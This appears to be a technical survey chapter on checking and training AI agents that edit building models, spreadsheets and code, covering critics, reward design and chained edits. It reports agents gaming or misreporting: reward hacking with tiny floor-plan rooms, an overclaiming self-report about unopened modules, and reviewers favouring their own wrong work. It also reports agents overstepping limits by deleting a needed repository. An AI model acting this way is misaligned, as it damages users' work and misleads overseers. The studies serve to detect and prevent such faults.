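The critic was an inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus, that started with a fresh context containing the task and the agent's changes. Two of the four designs also gave it a record of the agent's steps. It could run its own tests but could not change the work. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for log files, and the pattern passed the agent's own tests. The critic then tried a line with the date before the IP address. The pattern missed that line, and the agent corrected the pattern.

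Critics gave the most consistent gains, although on SWE-bench Verified the best self-check did almost as well at about one and a half times the baseline cost. Accuracy on Terminal-Bench rose from 62.7% with one round of review to 65.6% with two, but only to 66.1% with four. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how many of the corrected faults were in parts that depend on the edited one.

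Checking can also cause damage. To prepare for another test, one agent deleted a repository containing a script the task required. Another left test content in the branches it was supposed to deliver. Both agents failed tasks they had passed without the added check, which is a good reason to run tests on a copy.

### Whether model reviewers find faults that span elements

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 real code changes that had each introduced a bug developers later fixed. The best reviewers, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such reviewers should assist people rather than decide which changes to accept.

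This result and the gains from critics can both hold, because the two studies measure different things. A critic can raise the success rate while missing most faults, as long as it finds some that the agent can fix. The critics could also run the code, while the simplest reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* made a single pass over the changed lines.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) separately scored reviews of changes that caused problems in files depending on the changed code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.17 out of 1 on these when given only the changed lines and a summary, and 0.14 when also given information about the surrounding code and tests. The extra information was only about 500 tokens (short pieces of text), and the model could not open files. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a reviewer that can search the whole codebase would perform.

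*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 196 tasks with real construction documents, many of which contained planted faults. Some of its authors work for Nomic, whose document tools the study also tested. With ordinary tools, GPT-5.4 scored 84.3 out of 100 at finding references to drawings that didn't exist, and 55.0 at finding conflicts between drawings and written specifications. Nomic's tools raised the score for finding conflicts to 71.8 but lowered the score for finding bad references to 77.5.

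The agents did worst when they had to read the drawing itself. The four models averaged 5% when a label described the wrong element and the text alone didn't reveal the error. The agents relied heavily on extracting text, which discards the layout.

Splitting a large design among several reviewers makes these faults harder to find. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted 16 contradictions, each between two distant sections, in four long contracts and specifications. When nine models each read a whole document, they missed 21% to 38% of the contradictions. When five agents running the same model each reviewed a few sections and the system combined their reports, they missed 74% to 100%.

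The agents had received incorrect section labels, but a repeat with correct labels showed a similar drop on two documents and one model. The model found 87.5% of the contradictions when it read the whole document and 15.0% when the work was split. None of these documents was a design file, but the same cause applies to designs, because each reviewer checks only one of the two regions that the constraint links.

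### How many faulty edits get through

Suppose 20% of edits break something, and a check catches 70% of those but wrongly rejects 10% of good edits. Out of 100 edits, 20 are faulty and 6 of them get through, along with 72 of the 80 good ones. The share of accepted edits that are still broken is

6 / (6 + 72) ≈ 7.7%.

A check is less useful if it overlooks the same things as the agent. For example, if both search for the word `discount`, both will miss a cap in the settings file that doesn't contain that word.

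| Check | Faulty edits accepted | Good edits accepted | Accepted edits that are broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20.0% |
| Catches 70% of faulty edits | 6 | 72 | 7.7% |
| Can't see the faults in half of them, catches 70% of the rest | 13 | 72 | 15.3% |
| Can't see any of the faults | 20 | 72 | 21.7% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 1.8 | 64.8 | 2.7% |
| Two checks that miss the same faults but raise separate false alarms | 6 | 64.8 | 8.5% |

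A check that can't detect any of the faults is worse than no check, because it rejects only good edits. For the same reason, adding a second check that detects no additional faults raises the share of accepted edits that break the design from 7.7% to 8.5%.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much reviewers' findings overlap, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text. Together, two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one review with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4. The gain may therefore be due as much to the outside model's capability as to its being a different model.

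The 10% false-alarm rate in the example is realistic for a model. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), a model reviewer found almost every fault planted in small argument diagrams, but also flagged 11 of 112 correct ones (9.8%). Its verdict on 6.2% of the correct diagrams changed across three identical requests.

False alarms do more harm when the harness sends the edit back for repair. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) started with correct work and falsely blamed it for a later problem. The worst of 14 models damaged the work in 60.06% of its runs. The agents had no way to confirm or refute the claim, so a check that identifies the element and gives a measurement should cause less damage.

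Dastidar gives a formula that includes this effect. If p is the share of edits that are right at first, the share that are right after one round of checking and repair is

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr,

where c is the share of faulty edits that the check catches, r is the share of those that the agent repairs, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of false alarms that lead the agent to break a good edit. Take the example's figures, with the 75% repair rate from Dastidar's spreadsheet test and b = 60%, close to the worst case above. Then

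p′ = 0.8 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.6) + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.857.

The share of correct edits rises from 80% to 85.7%. If the check can't detect half of the faults, c falls to 35% and p′ to about 80.5%, hardly better than the 80% without a check.

### Who writes the rules, and how often to run them

Some rules can be used on many projects. buildingSMART's *Detailed Information for Normative Rules* describes a process in which a developer writes a new IFC rule and the validation team reviews it before adding it to the service. Other requirements, such as a fire rating for every door, are specific to one project, and someone on that project has to state them.

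The specification for a single edit has to come from the client's request. An agent can draft it, but an agent that omits the joined walls from the draft will probably miss them in the edit too. It is safer for software to add the dependent elements it can calculate, and for a person to approve the specification before the agent starts.

If a requirement can be written as a program, a program should check it. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), fixed checks found all 27 faults planted in manuscript material and raised no false alarms on clean versions, while a general AI reviewer found 11 of the faults. The comparison favours the fixed checks because they targeted these types of fault, but a program written to check a known design constraint has the same advantage.

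Full checks can be slow on large models. According to the instructions on skills.sh, one group of IFC schema rules makes validation 10 to 100 times slower, and buildingSMART's online service accepts files only up to 256 MB. Selective checking saves time by rerunning only the constraints that involve a changed element. This misses nothing if the software has a complete record of which elements each constraint involves, because an edit can't break a constraint that involves none of the changed elements.

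If the dependency graph is missing a link, both the agent and the selective check will overlook the part that depends on the edited one. Software should also work out what changed by comparing the files, without relying on the agent's report. In an earlier example, an agent reported deleting one slab when it had removed 273 elements.

### Passing a check without meeting its purpose

An agent that has to clear a clash between a pipe and a wall could delete the pipe, which would remove the clash from the report but leave the building without that pipe.

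Agents can also test the wrong thing without meaning to cheat. In one run described by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, Kimi K2.7 Code confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked word changes that the task didn't allow. In another, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that a database query gave the right output but missed a speed requirement.

An agent's account of its own review can also mislead. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program that handles payments. The statement was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of the modules, and it missed two of four planted faults.

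The harness should run the required checks itself and keep the tests and rules where the agent can't edit them. It should also require approval to delete a constraint, and record which files a reviewer opened.

### A checking sequence

None of these studies tested a complete sequence of checks, but together they support this one:

1. Before the edit, save a snapshot and record its existing violations. Write down the requested change, the dependents that must follow and the elements that may change.
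2. After each editing step, reject a file that won't open or has an invalid format. Show the agent any other problems without blocking it.
3. When the agent has finished, compile, rebuild or recalculate the whole artifact.
4. Compare the result with the snapshot, including relationships, and with the specification from step 1.
5. Run the rules and tests that involve anything that changed, and report new or worse violations. For a workbook or parametric part, also change an input in a copy and check that the dependents follow.
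6. Give the request and the changes to a separate model that can read the whole design and run tests on a copy. Ask it to support each finding with a failed test, a measurement or a named element.
7. Return the supported findings to the agent for at most two rounds of repair, and repeat steps 3 to 5 after each. If a fault remains, restore the snapshot.
8. Run every rule and test once more before the commit. Ask a person to review requirements that the checks don't cover, and any edit where a missed fault would be costly.

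## Training agents to carry changes through

An automated check that can reject faulty edits can also help train an agent to make fewer of them. Developers can have the agent attempt thousands of edits and reinforce what it did in the ones that pass. Zhang and colleagues did this for digital models of buildings with IfcEdit, a method released in November 2026. It first trains the agent to imitate a stronger model's successful edits, then trains it on the results of its own attempts.

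### Generating tasks that software can check

Zhang and colleagues kept their 13 real projects for testing and generated the training buildings from a public collection of floor plans. They turned each plan into a complete IFC model with walls, doors, rooms and storeys. They varied the units, the IFC version and how shapes were stored to imitate exports from real design programs. About a fifth of the models omit wall connections and space boundaries, as some real exports do.

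The software then filled in 284 task templates, such as moving a wall that bounds rooms, with elements and measurements from these buildings. Each task has a specification for the four checks (validity, intent, dependency and preservation). Before accepting a task, the software tested a scripted solution, which had to pass all four, and a deliberately wrong one, which had to fail. This exposes broken checks, although checks that reject one wrong solution may still accept others.

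Kimi K3 reworded most of the instructions, in styles from terse engineering requests to detailed client briefs. Software rejected any rewording that changed an ID, number or unit.

### Imitating a stronger model

Kimi K3 also served as the teacher. It received each instruction and building, along with a recipe of about 12,000 characters on how to make edits. The recipe explained, for example, how to update joined walls, rooms and boundary surfaces after moving a wall.

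Kimi K3 passed all four checks in 95.8% of its 24,276 attempts. Zhang and colleagues discarded the failures, duplicates and a few overlong records, and set some aside for validation. This left 19,141 episodes for training, each a full record of the reasoning, tool calls and results for one task. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned to reproduce Kimi K3's reasoning and tool calls. The smaller model's prompt left out the recipe, so it had to learn the procedures from the examples.

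### Learning from its own attempts

Imitation covers only situations the teacher encountered. A small model makes other mistakes and has few examples of how to recover from them, so in the second stage the model attempted tasks itself. The tasks came from a pool of 5,895, about a third of them new. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the final building passed all four checks, and 0 otherwise.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares eight attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage

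A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose all eight attempts move the wall in the earlier example correctly, but only two also update the corridor walls and room outlines. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so μ = 0.25 and σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. The two complete edits therefore have an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six have about −0.58. If the reward depended only on moving the wall correctly, all eight would get 1, and training would not favor the complete edits.

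The reward doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. An attempt that misses a single corridor wall gets the same −0.58 as one that does nothing. The model can learn only from groups of attempts with both successes and failures, so the software dropped tasks the model had already solved in four out of four trials. During training, the software also replaced any group whose eight rewards were equal.

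### How much each stage added

The table shows strict success on IfcEditBench, by the tiers described earlier. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, went through the same two stages.

| Tier | 9B, untrained | 9B, after imitation | 9B, after both stages | 27B, after both stages | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: one element or a question | 42.0% | 86.5% | 89.0% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| 1: openings follow; most creations and deletions | 12.5% | 78.0% | 86.5% | 90.4% | 89.3% |
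| 2: rooms follow | 1.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% |
| 3: joined walls follow | 13.0% | 80.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 70.0% |
| All | 16.08% | 79.15% | 86.78% | 91.76% | 88.04% |

Much of the first gain came from making edits at all. The 9B model wrongly made no change on 70.3% of tasks before imitation, 7.9% after it, and 4.4% after the second stage. But the model also learned to update dependents. After imitation, it solved 75% of tier 2 tasks, compared with 38% for Gemma 4 31B, which had no special training but rarely failed to edit the file.

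Both trained models did better than their teacher, Kimi K3, in tiers 2 and 3. One likely reason is that Kimi K3 was tested without the recipe and with half as many rounds as it had when producing the examples. Zhang and colleagues did not test any model on IfcEditBench with the recipe in its prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the gain a better prompt could have achieved without training.

The second stage added 7.75 points to the 9B model's score on tasks that both versions completed (95% confidence interval 5.79 to 9.47). Using the 27B model for imitation instead added a similar 9.15 points. More examples would probably have helped less, since imitation with half as many scored only 0.70 points lower, a difference within the noise.

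### Leaving dependents out of the reward

Zhang and colleagues repeated the second stage with a reward that required only a valid file and the requested change. The differences in the table come from paired tasks, so they don't exactly match the scores.

| Test | Reward uses all four checks | Reward uses validity and intent | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IfcEditBench | 86.78 | 82.01 | −4.83 (−6.65 to −3.10) |
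| BIM-Edit | 55.19 | 52.14 | −3.06 (−4.89 to −1.29) |
| BIBIMBAP | 54.50 | 57.75 | +3.25 (−0.25 to +7.42) |

The simpler reward still improved on imitation alone, which scored 79.15% on IfcEditBench, but it produced less than half the second-stage gain of the full reward. The full reward should have some advantage on IfcEditBench because the benchmark uses the same four checks. The simpler reward's lower score on BIM-Edit is more independent evidence, although the researchers used their own reconstruction of that benchmark's scorer.

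The BIBIMBAP result could be chance. The benchmark has only 100 tasks, and the 27B model's score on it ranged from 57.25 to 65.83 across versions saved during the second stage. The 9B model was trained only once with each reward, and the intervals don't include variation between runs. Since the simpler reward dropped both the dependency and preservation checks, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

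Showing the trained 9B agent the checkers' verdicts during a task made no clear difference to its score, and neither did doubling its rounds to 40. The agent had never seen verdicts during training, so it had no practice using them.

### How well the training transfers

The buildings in IfcEditBench were new to the trained models, but the task templates were not. Scores rose less on the two outside benchmarks.

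| Test | 9B, before and after | 27B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IfcEditBench | 16.1 → 86.8 | 59.4 → 91.8 |
| BIM-Edit | 21.5 → 55.2 | 35.3 → 56.9 |
| BIBIMBAP | 30.3 → 54.5 | 52.7 → 63.8 |

Deletion transferred worst. The trained 27B model solved 97.3% of the deletions in IfcEditBench but scored only 30.0% on those in BIBIMBAP, up from 26.7% before training. IfcEditBench's instructions state what should happen to the dependents, such as the opening left by a deleted door, so a model can do well there without learning to infer it.

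The outside benchmarks had some influence on training. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 33 real building files to choose realistic ways of storing shapes, and 24 of those files came from BIM-Edit and two from BIBIMBAP. The survey influenced only the style of the training buildings, so its effect was probably small.

A practitioner also compared 20 pairs of results from the outside benchmarks without knowing which model had produced each result. The practitioner preferred the trained 9B model's result in ten pairs and the other result in two, judged seven to be ties, and left one unanswered. This is weak evidence of an advantage because the selection rules favoured pairs in which the trained model had the higher benchmark score. It had the higher score in 13 of the 20.

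### Rewards for spreadsheets and CAD

*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO, without an imitation stage, to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, on 5,928 tasks drawn from an Excel forum. Better instructions and spreadsheet tools raised its success on SpreadsheetBench from 12.0% to 19.3%, and training raised it further to 23.4%. On a separate set of business tasks, training raised success from 8.4% to 17.2%.

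An attempt earned 1 if every cell in a specified answer region had the right value, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on the rest of the workbook, and only calculated values were compared. If the answer region in the earlier sales example were the net figure, an agent that typed in 990 would earn as much as one that repaired the formulas. The prompt included an instruction to make the smallest necessary change, but the reward did not enforce it.

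In *TOOLCAD*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to build CAD parts from text descriptions. Their success rates rose from 41.2% and 43.7% after imitation to 61.8% and 63.9% after reinforcement learning. The reward relied on a third language model, which judged from the record of each attempt whether the part was right. This judge was correct in 82.7% of test cases, but in only 65.2% of those with five or more pieces, so the agent could earn a reward for a wrong part. The task was not editing, but the same problem would affect an editing agent trained with this kind of reward.

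The agent also earned rewards for steps that the CAD software ran successfully. This reward would not distinguish the three plates in the earlier example, because they all rebuild without an error.

### Training against over-editing in code

Developers usually train coding models by rewarding patches that pass tests. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports that this raises pass rates but also makes edits larger. As training continues, the model increasingly rewrites correct code to fix bugs that don't exist.

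*CROCODIL* (2026) adds a penalty for large edits by multiplying two scores:

R = R_sim × R_exec,

where R_sim measures how similar the edited function is to the original and R_exec measures whether it does what the task requires. Multiplying them prevents the model from earning a reward by doing nothing. Unchanged code has perfect similarity, but if it fails the task, the reward is 1 × 0 = 0.

A reward like this could encourage under-editing if applied to a whole codebase. In the online shop, a patch that changes only `discount` stays closer to the original than one that also corrects the invoice code, so it gets a higher reward if the tests don't cover invoices. IfcEdit avoids this problem because its preservation check limits which elements may change but doesn't penalise the number of changes.

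Even without that problem, edit size is a crude target. *PreciseCoder* found that it is only weakly correlated with whether the edit passes the tests, so training for smaller edits lowers the pass rate. It proposes a score that correlates with both size and passing. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) plants bugs in programs and rewards fixes that are both correct and small. It reports an improvement of up to 31.4% on a measure that combines the two.

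Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted faults in solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest correct fix for each. Models trained by imitation overfitted to the kinds of fault in their examples, while reinforcement learning gave the best results on new kinds. Simply telling models to preserve the original code also reduced the paper's measure of excess editing by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and raised the share of correct fixes by 2.3 percentage points.

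### When a missing constraint does the most harm

Lara, Milios and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model to draw floor plans from a list of rooms, their sizes and the connections between them. At first, they rewarded the model only for connecting the rooms correctly. It learned to draw tiny rooms, which were easier to connect but ignored the requested sizes. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

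They changed the reward to 0 for an unreadable plan or one with overlapping rooms. Any other plan earned the average of a connection score and

max(0, 1 − |A − A*| / A*),

where A is the plan's total area and A* is the requested total. A plan with perfect connections but only a tenth of the requested area now earns (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55 instead of 1.

Training with the new reward cut the share of eight-room plans with overlaps from 37% to 13%, and their average number of connection errors from 0.41 to 0.15. But their average error in individual room areas rose from 8% to 10%, with similar small increases for plans with five, six and seven rooms. The reward covers only the total area, so it can miss the fault in the opening example, where the old and new room areas both add up to 35.0 square metres.

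Leaving a constraint out of the reward probably does the most harm when breaking that constraint makes the rest of the reward easier to earn. Shrinking the rooms made the connections easier to draw, so the model had a strong incentive to do it. Leaving a corridor wall too short doesn't make it easier to move the main wall correctly, which may be why IfcEdit's simpler reward still produced some improvement.

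A reward can also penalise a correct change, as the checks did when they rejected the practitioner-approved wall move in the Munich house. The same can happen in the one-fifth of training buildings that omit space boundaries. In those buildings, an agent that moves a wall and correctly updates the adjacent room receives a reward of 0, while one that leaves the room's outline wrong can receive 1. Since software generated the training buildings, it could keep a separate record of which rooms touch which walls for the checks to use.

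## When each edit builds on earlier ones

The training and most of the tests described so far treat each edit as a separate task on an artifact without faults. In ordinary use, an agent's next edit starts from the result of its last one, including any faults that nobody noticed.

In the online shop, an agent changed `discount` to return 0.10 instead of 10 but did not update the invoice code, so a €200 order costs €199.80. Suppose the owner then asks for a page that shows customers how much they have saved. The agent subtracts the invoice total from the list price, which is a sensible method, but the page shows €0.20 instead of €20. If the agent multiplies the result by 100 because it looks too small, the page will show €20, but this will become €2,000 once someone corrects the invoice code.

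Most coding benchmarks can't detect this problem because they start every task from code that human developers wrote. The invoice code would be correct at the start of the second task, so the savings page would pass. The benchmark would record one failure and one success, while the real shop would have two faults.

### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had agents work through chains of 20 requests, each chain on a single codebase. Their benchmark, BOBA-BENCH, appeared in November 2026 and contains 280 chains from 140 open-source Python projects. Each chain follows a stretch of a project's real history. A language model wrote each request from the tests the developers had added at that point, and the developers' own patches pass every test in the chain.

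The agent starts a new conversation for each request and sees the codebase as the previous request left it. It doesn't see the tests that grade its work and isn't told whether its earlier work passed. After each request, the hidden tests check the new behaviour and the earlier behaviour that should still work, and the chain continues whether or not they pass.

Ten models made eight attempts at each chain. The request figures in the table come from the first attempt only.

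| Model | Requests completed | Chains completed | Chains with no failure at any point | Attempts that broke a passing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
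| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

A chain counts as completed if the final codebase passes every test, even if something failed along the way. The models completed 51% of chains on average.

The failures were concentrated in particular chains. Of the 280 chains, 44 were completed by none of the ten models on the first attempt, and 46 were completed by all of them. If the models had failed independently, there would have been fewer than one chain in each group.

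### How a small failure rate adds up

If an agent fails 3% of requests and the failures are independent, the share of 20-request chains with no failure is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

If the agent fails on 6% of requests, about 29% of 20-request chains have no failure (0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29). For 95% of chains to have no failure, the agent could fail on only about one request in 390.

Among chains with no failure so far, the chance of failing the next request ranged from about 3% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Given each model's own rate, the formula predicts its share of failure-free chains to within three percentage points. No model's rate was lower in the last five requests than in the first five.

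The formula doesn't predict how many chains end with every test passing, because agents sometimes repair an earlier failure. Something broke in 1,697 of the 2,800 first attempts, and 360 of those (21%) ended with everything working.

### Why the success rate is both 95% and 66–84%

Cuadron and Gupta report that the models complete 95% of requests taken one at a time, well above the 66–84% in the table. Most of this difference comes from how the benchmark scores old failures. If a test from request 3 still fails after request 4, then request 4 counts as failed, and so does every later request until the agent repairs the fault. If the agent never repairs a failure at request 3, 18 requests count as failed.

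Across the ten models, 8.6% of requests had a new failure, and another 18.3% failed only because of an older one. When the codebase had no old failures, 6.6% of requests had a new failure, so about 93% succeeded, close to the 95% success rate for single requests.

In a separate comparison, the models completed between 93.2% and 96.5% of requests when working on the developers' own code. These rates may be slightly high, because the comparison includes only points in a chain that the model could reach by completing every earlier request, with retries allowed.

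### How agents break their own earlier work

In 85% of cases where a chain's first failure broke behaviour that had worked, the agent had added that behaviour itself for an earlier request in the same chain, typically three requests back. It could no longer see the conversation in which it had written the code.

In one chain, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 added three decorators, which are labels a programmer places above a function. Two of them could each turn a function into a command when used alone. Request 9 was to let programmers combine all three on one function, and did not mention using one alone.

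The agent searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve. It saw that the decorators came from the latest commit, its own work on request 8, and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". After its redesign, a decorator used alone no longer created a command. All 41 visible application tests passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain. Five of the other nine models completed the request on their first attempt.

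This edit would have passed if only the new behaviour had been tested. In 38.5% of first failures, the edit also passed every test for the new request and broke only earlier behaviour.

The agents' own testing hardly helped. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, but even after a passing run, 8.3% of submissions failed the new request's tests or broke earlier ones, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Depending on the model, only 14–33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, usually within one or two requests.

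### Whether a faulty base makes the next request harder

New failures were more than twice as common on a codebase with an earlier failure (15.8%) as on one without (6.6%). Hard requests tend to occur together, so this alone doesn't show that the earlier failure caused the new one. Cuadron and Gupta therefore had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code. The table counts only failures of the new request's own tests.

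| Model | Failed after its own unnoticed failure | Failed from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The difference is clear for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. For Claude Fable 5, it could be due to chance.

An agent's earlier work might make later work harder because its code is difficult to build on even when it works, a form of technical debt, or because the code contains failures that nobody has repaired. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta compared the developers' code with code that an agent had written and that passed every test. The next request succeeded almost as often on the agent's code as on the developers' code, with a success rate between 3.6 points lower and 0.8 points higher.

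Pan, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with a different experimental design in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026). Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

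Agents' success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. On the first task, where both versions start from the same code, the rate was 1.8 points higher in the own-code version, so chance is unlikely to explain the later drop. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

The last column of the next table covers only the new task. The first two percentages are stricter because they also require every test from earlier tasks to pass.

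| State of the agent's code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Under the stricter measure, the overall gap is 14.0 points. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because an agent that inherits a failing test must repair it, unasked, before any later task can count. The 7.6-point drop on the new task is better evidence that old failures hinder new work.

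The disadvantage of starting from the agent's code disappeared when that code passed all earlier tests. Pan and colleagues excluded tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved and a few they couldn't check. The success rate on the remaining tasks was 2.7 points higher when starting from the agent's code than from the developers' (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

In the unidiff project, an agent had to add a function that reads a patch from text. Its code lost the line endings when splitting the text into lines, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text. The agent handled the text correctly when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own earlier code, it copied the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

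A second case shows that an edit can pass its tests and still cause failures later. An agent had to make a scheduling program, parse_crontab, work with Python 3. The developers had defined some missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Its code passed the tests for the first two tasks. By the third task, the project contained newer code that relied on those names, and 8 of 10 tests failed.

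### Regressions and code quality in an earlier benchmark

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) found frequent regressions over long sequences of edits. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project, and the goal is to pass the tests of a newer version. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart.

Two agents share the work for up to 20 rounds. One reads the failing tests and writes down at most five requirements, and the other changes the code to meet them. If the project starts with n₀ passing tests and the newer version passes n*, a codebase that passes n tests scores

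a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n ≥ n₀, and a = (n − n₀) / n₀ otherwise.

Suppose the old version passes 40 tests and the new one passes 60. A codebase that passes 50 tests scores 0.5, and one that passes only 30 scores −0.25. The overall score is a weighted average over the rounds,

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ,

where i is the round. If γ is greater than 1, later rounds count more, so an agent loses marks if its early changes make later progress harder.

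Chen and colleagues also measured how often a model finished a task without a regression in any round. Most of the 20 models did so in fewer than 25% of tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. The instructions forbade the agents to run tests, which probably made regressions more common than they would be in practice.

On tasks that the models solved, 15 of the 20 models followed surface conventions, such as naming and line length, better than the developers did. But code from all 20 scored worse than the developers' code on a maintainability index that reflects code complexity. The comparison doesn't show whether the added complexity caused any of the regressions. The two later studies tested this more directly by comparing later work that builds on agents' code with later work that builds on developers' code.

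### What a review or a failure message can recover

Having another model review each result before the next request may be an unreliable safeguard. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished implementations to review, half of them wrong. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, but they were right only 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Seven of them accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The GPT models also accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37–52% of other models'.

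These faults were probably harder to find than most, because the agents that wrote the code had usually tested it before submitting it. This may be one reason the critics described earlier helped more. But the faults are also typical of those that would carry over to the next request.

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 77.0% of the wrong implementations and rejected 7.8% of the correct ones. If 8.6% of requests have a new failure, about 7.3% of the work it accepted would still be broken, and it would reject about 71 correct results per 1,000 requests.

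Reliable external feedback helped more. After each failed request except the last, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22.1 for GLM-5.3 and was statistically clear for seven of the ten models.

The repairs also increased the share of attempts that broke a passing test. This share rose for every model, by 3.2 to 8.9 percentage points, although the increase was statistically clear for only four models. Each repair took place in a new conversation, so the agent had to figure out how the code worked before fixing it.

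Naming the failing tests made repairs more effective. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of failures in one round when told which tests had failed, and 16.8% when told only that something had failed. Repeating the vague message for up to four rounds raised the repair rate only to 28.8%. But naming the failing tests also led to more repair rounds that broke a passing test, 12.0% compared with 7.2% for the vague message.

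False alarms cancelled some of the gain. On a subset of 100 chains, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69 with no messages and 76 with accurate ones. It completed 71 when the messages also rejected one correct request in ten, and 67 when they rejected half of the correct requests.

A successful repair seems to remove the problem for later requests. In earlier runs with five models, the next request failed 3–12% of the time after a successful repair and 23–31% after an unsuccessful one. Some of this difference may be because the successful repairs involved easier parts of the project.

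### How far these results apply to ordinary coding

The results probably look worse than they would in ordinary development because the tests were hidden. A developer would normally add tests for each request to the project, where the agent could run them before the next request. When Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for earlier requests in the codebase, success on the next request rose by 4–5 points for the two models with clean results, whether the agent or the developers had written the earlier code.

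Hidden tests can even cause a regression. In a project called lkml, an early request removed a colon from a text format, but the project's visible tests still required it. Claude Fable 5 later saw those tests fail, put the colon back and reported that all 87 tests passed. Restoring the colon broke two hidden tests. A developer who had changed the format would probably have updated the visible tests too.

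Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. An AI judge reran the doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures in BOBA-BENCH (17%) to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. However, for 4,614 of the 4,787, another model or attempt had completed the same request. AI models wrote and checked the requests, and a planned human review has not yet taken place.

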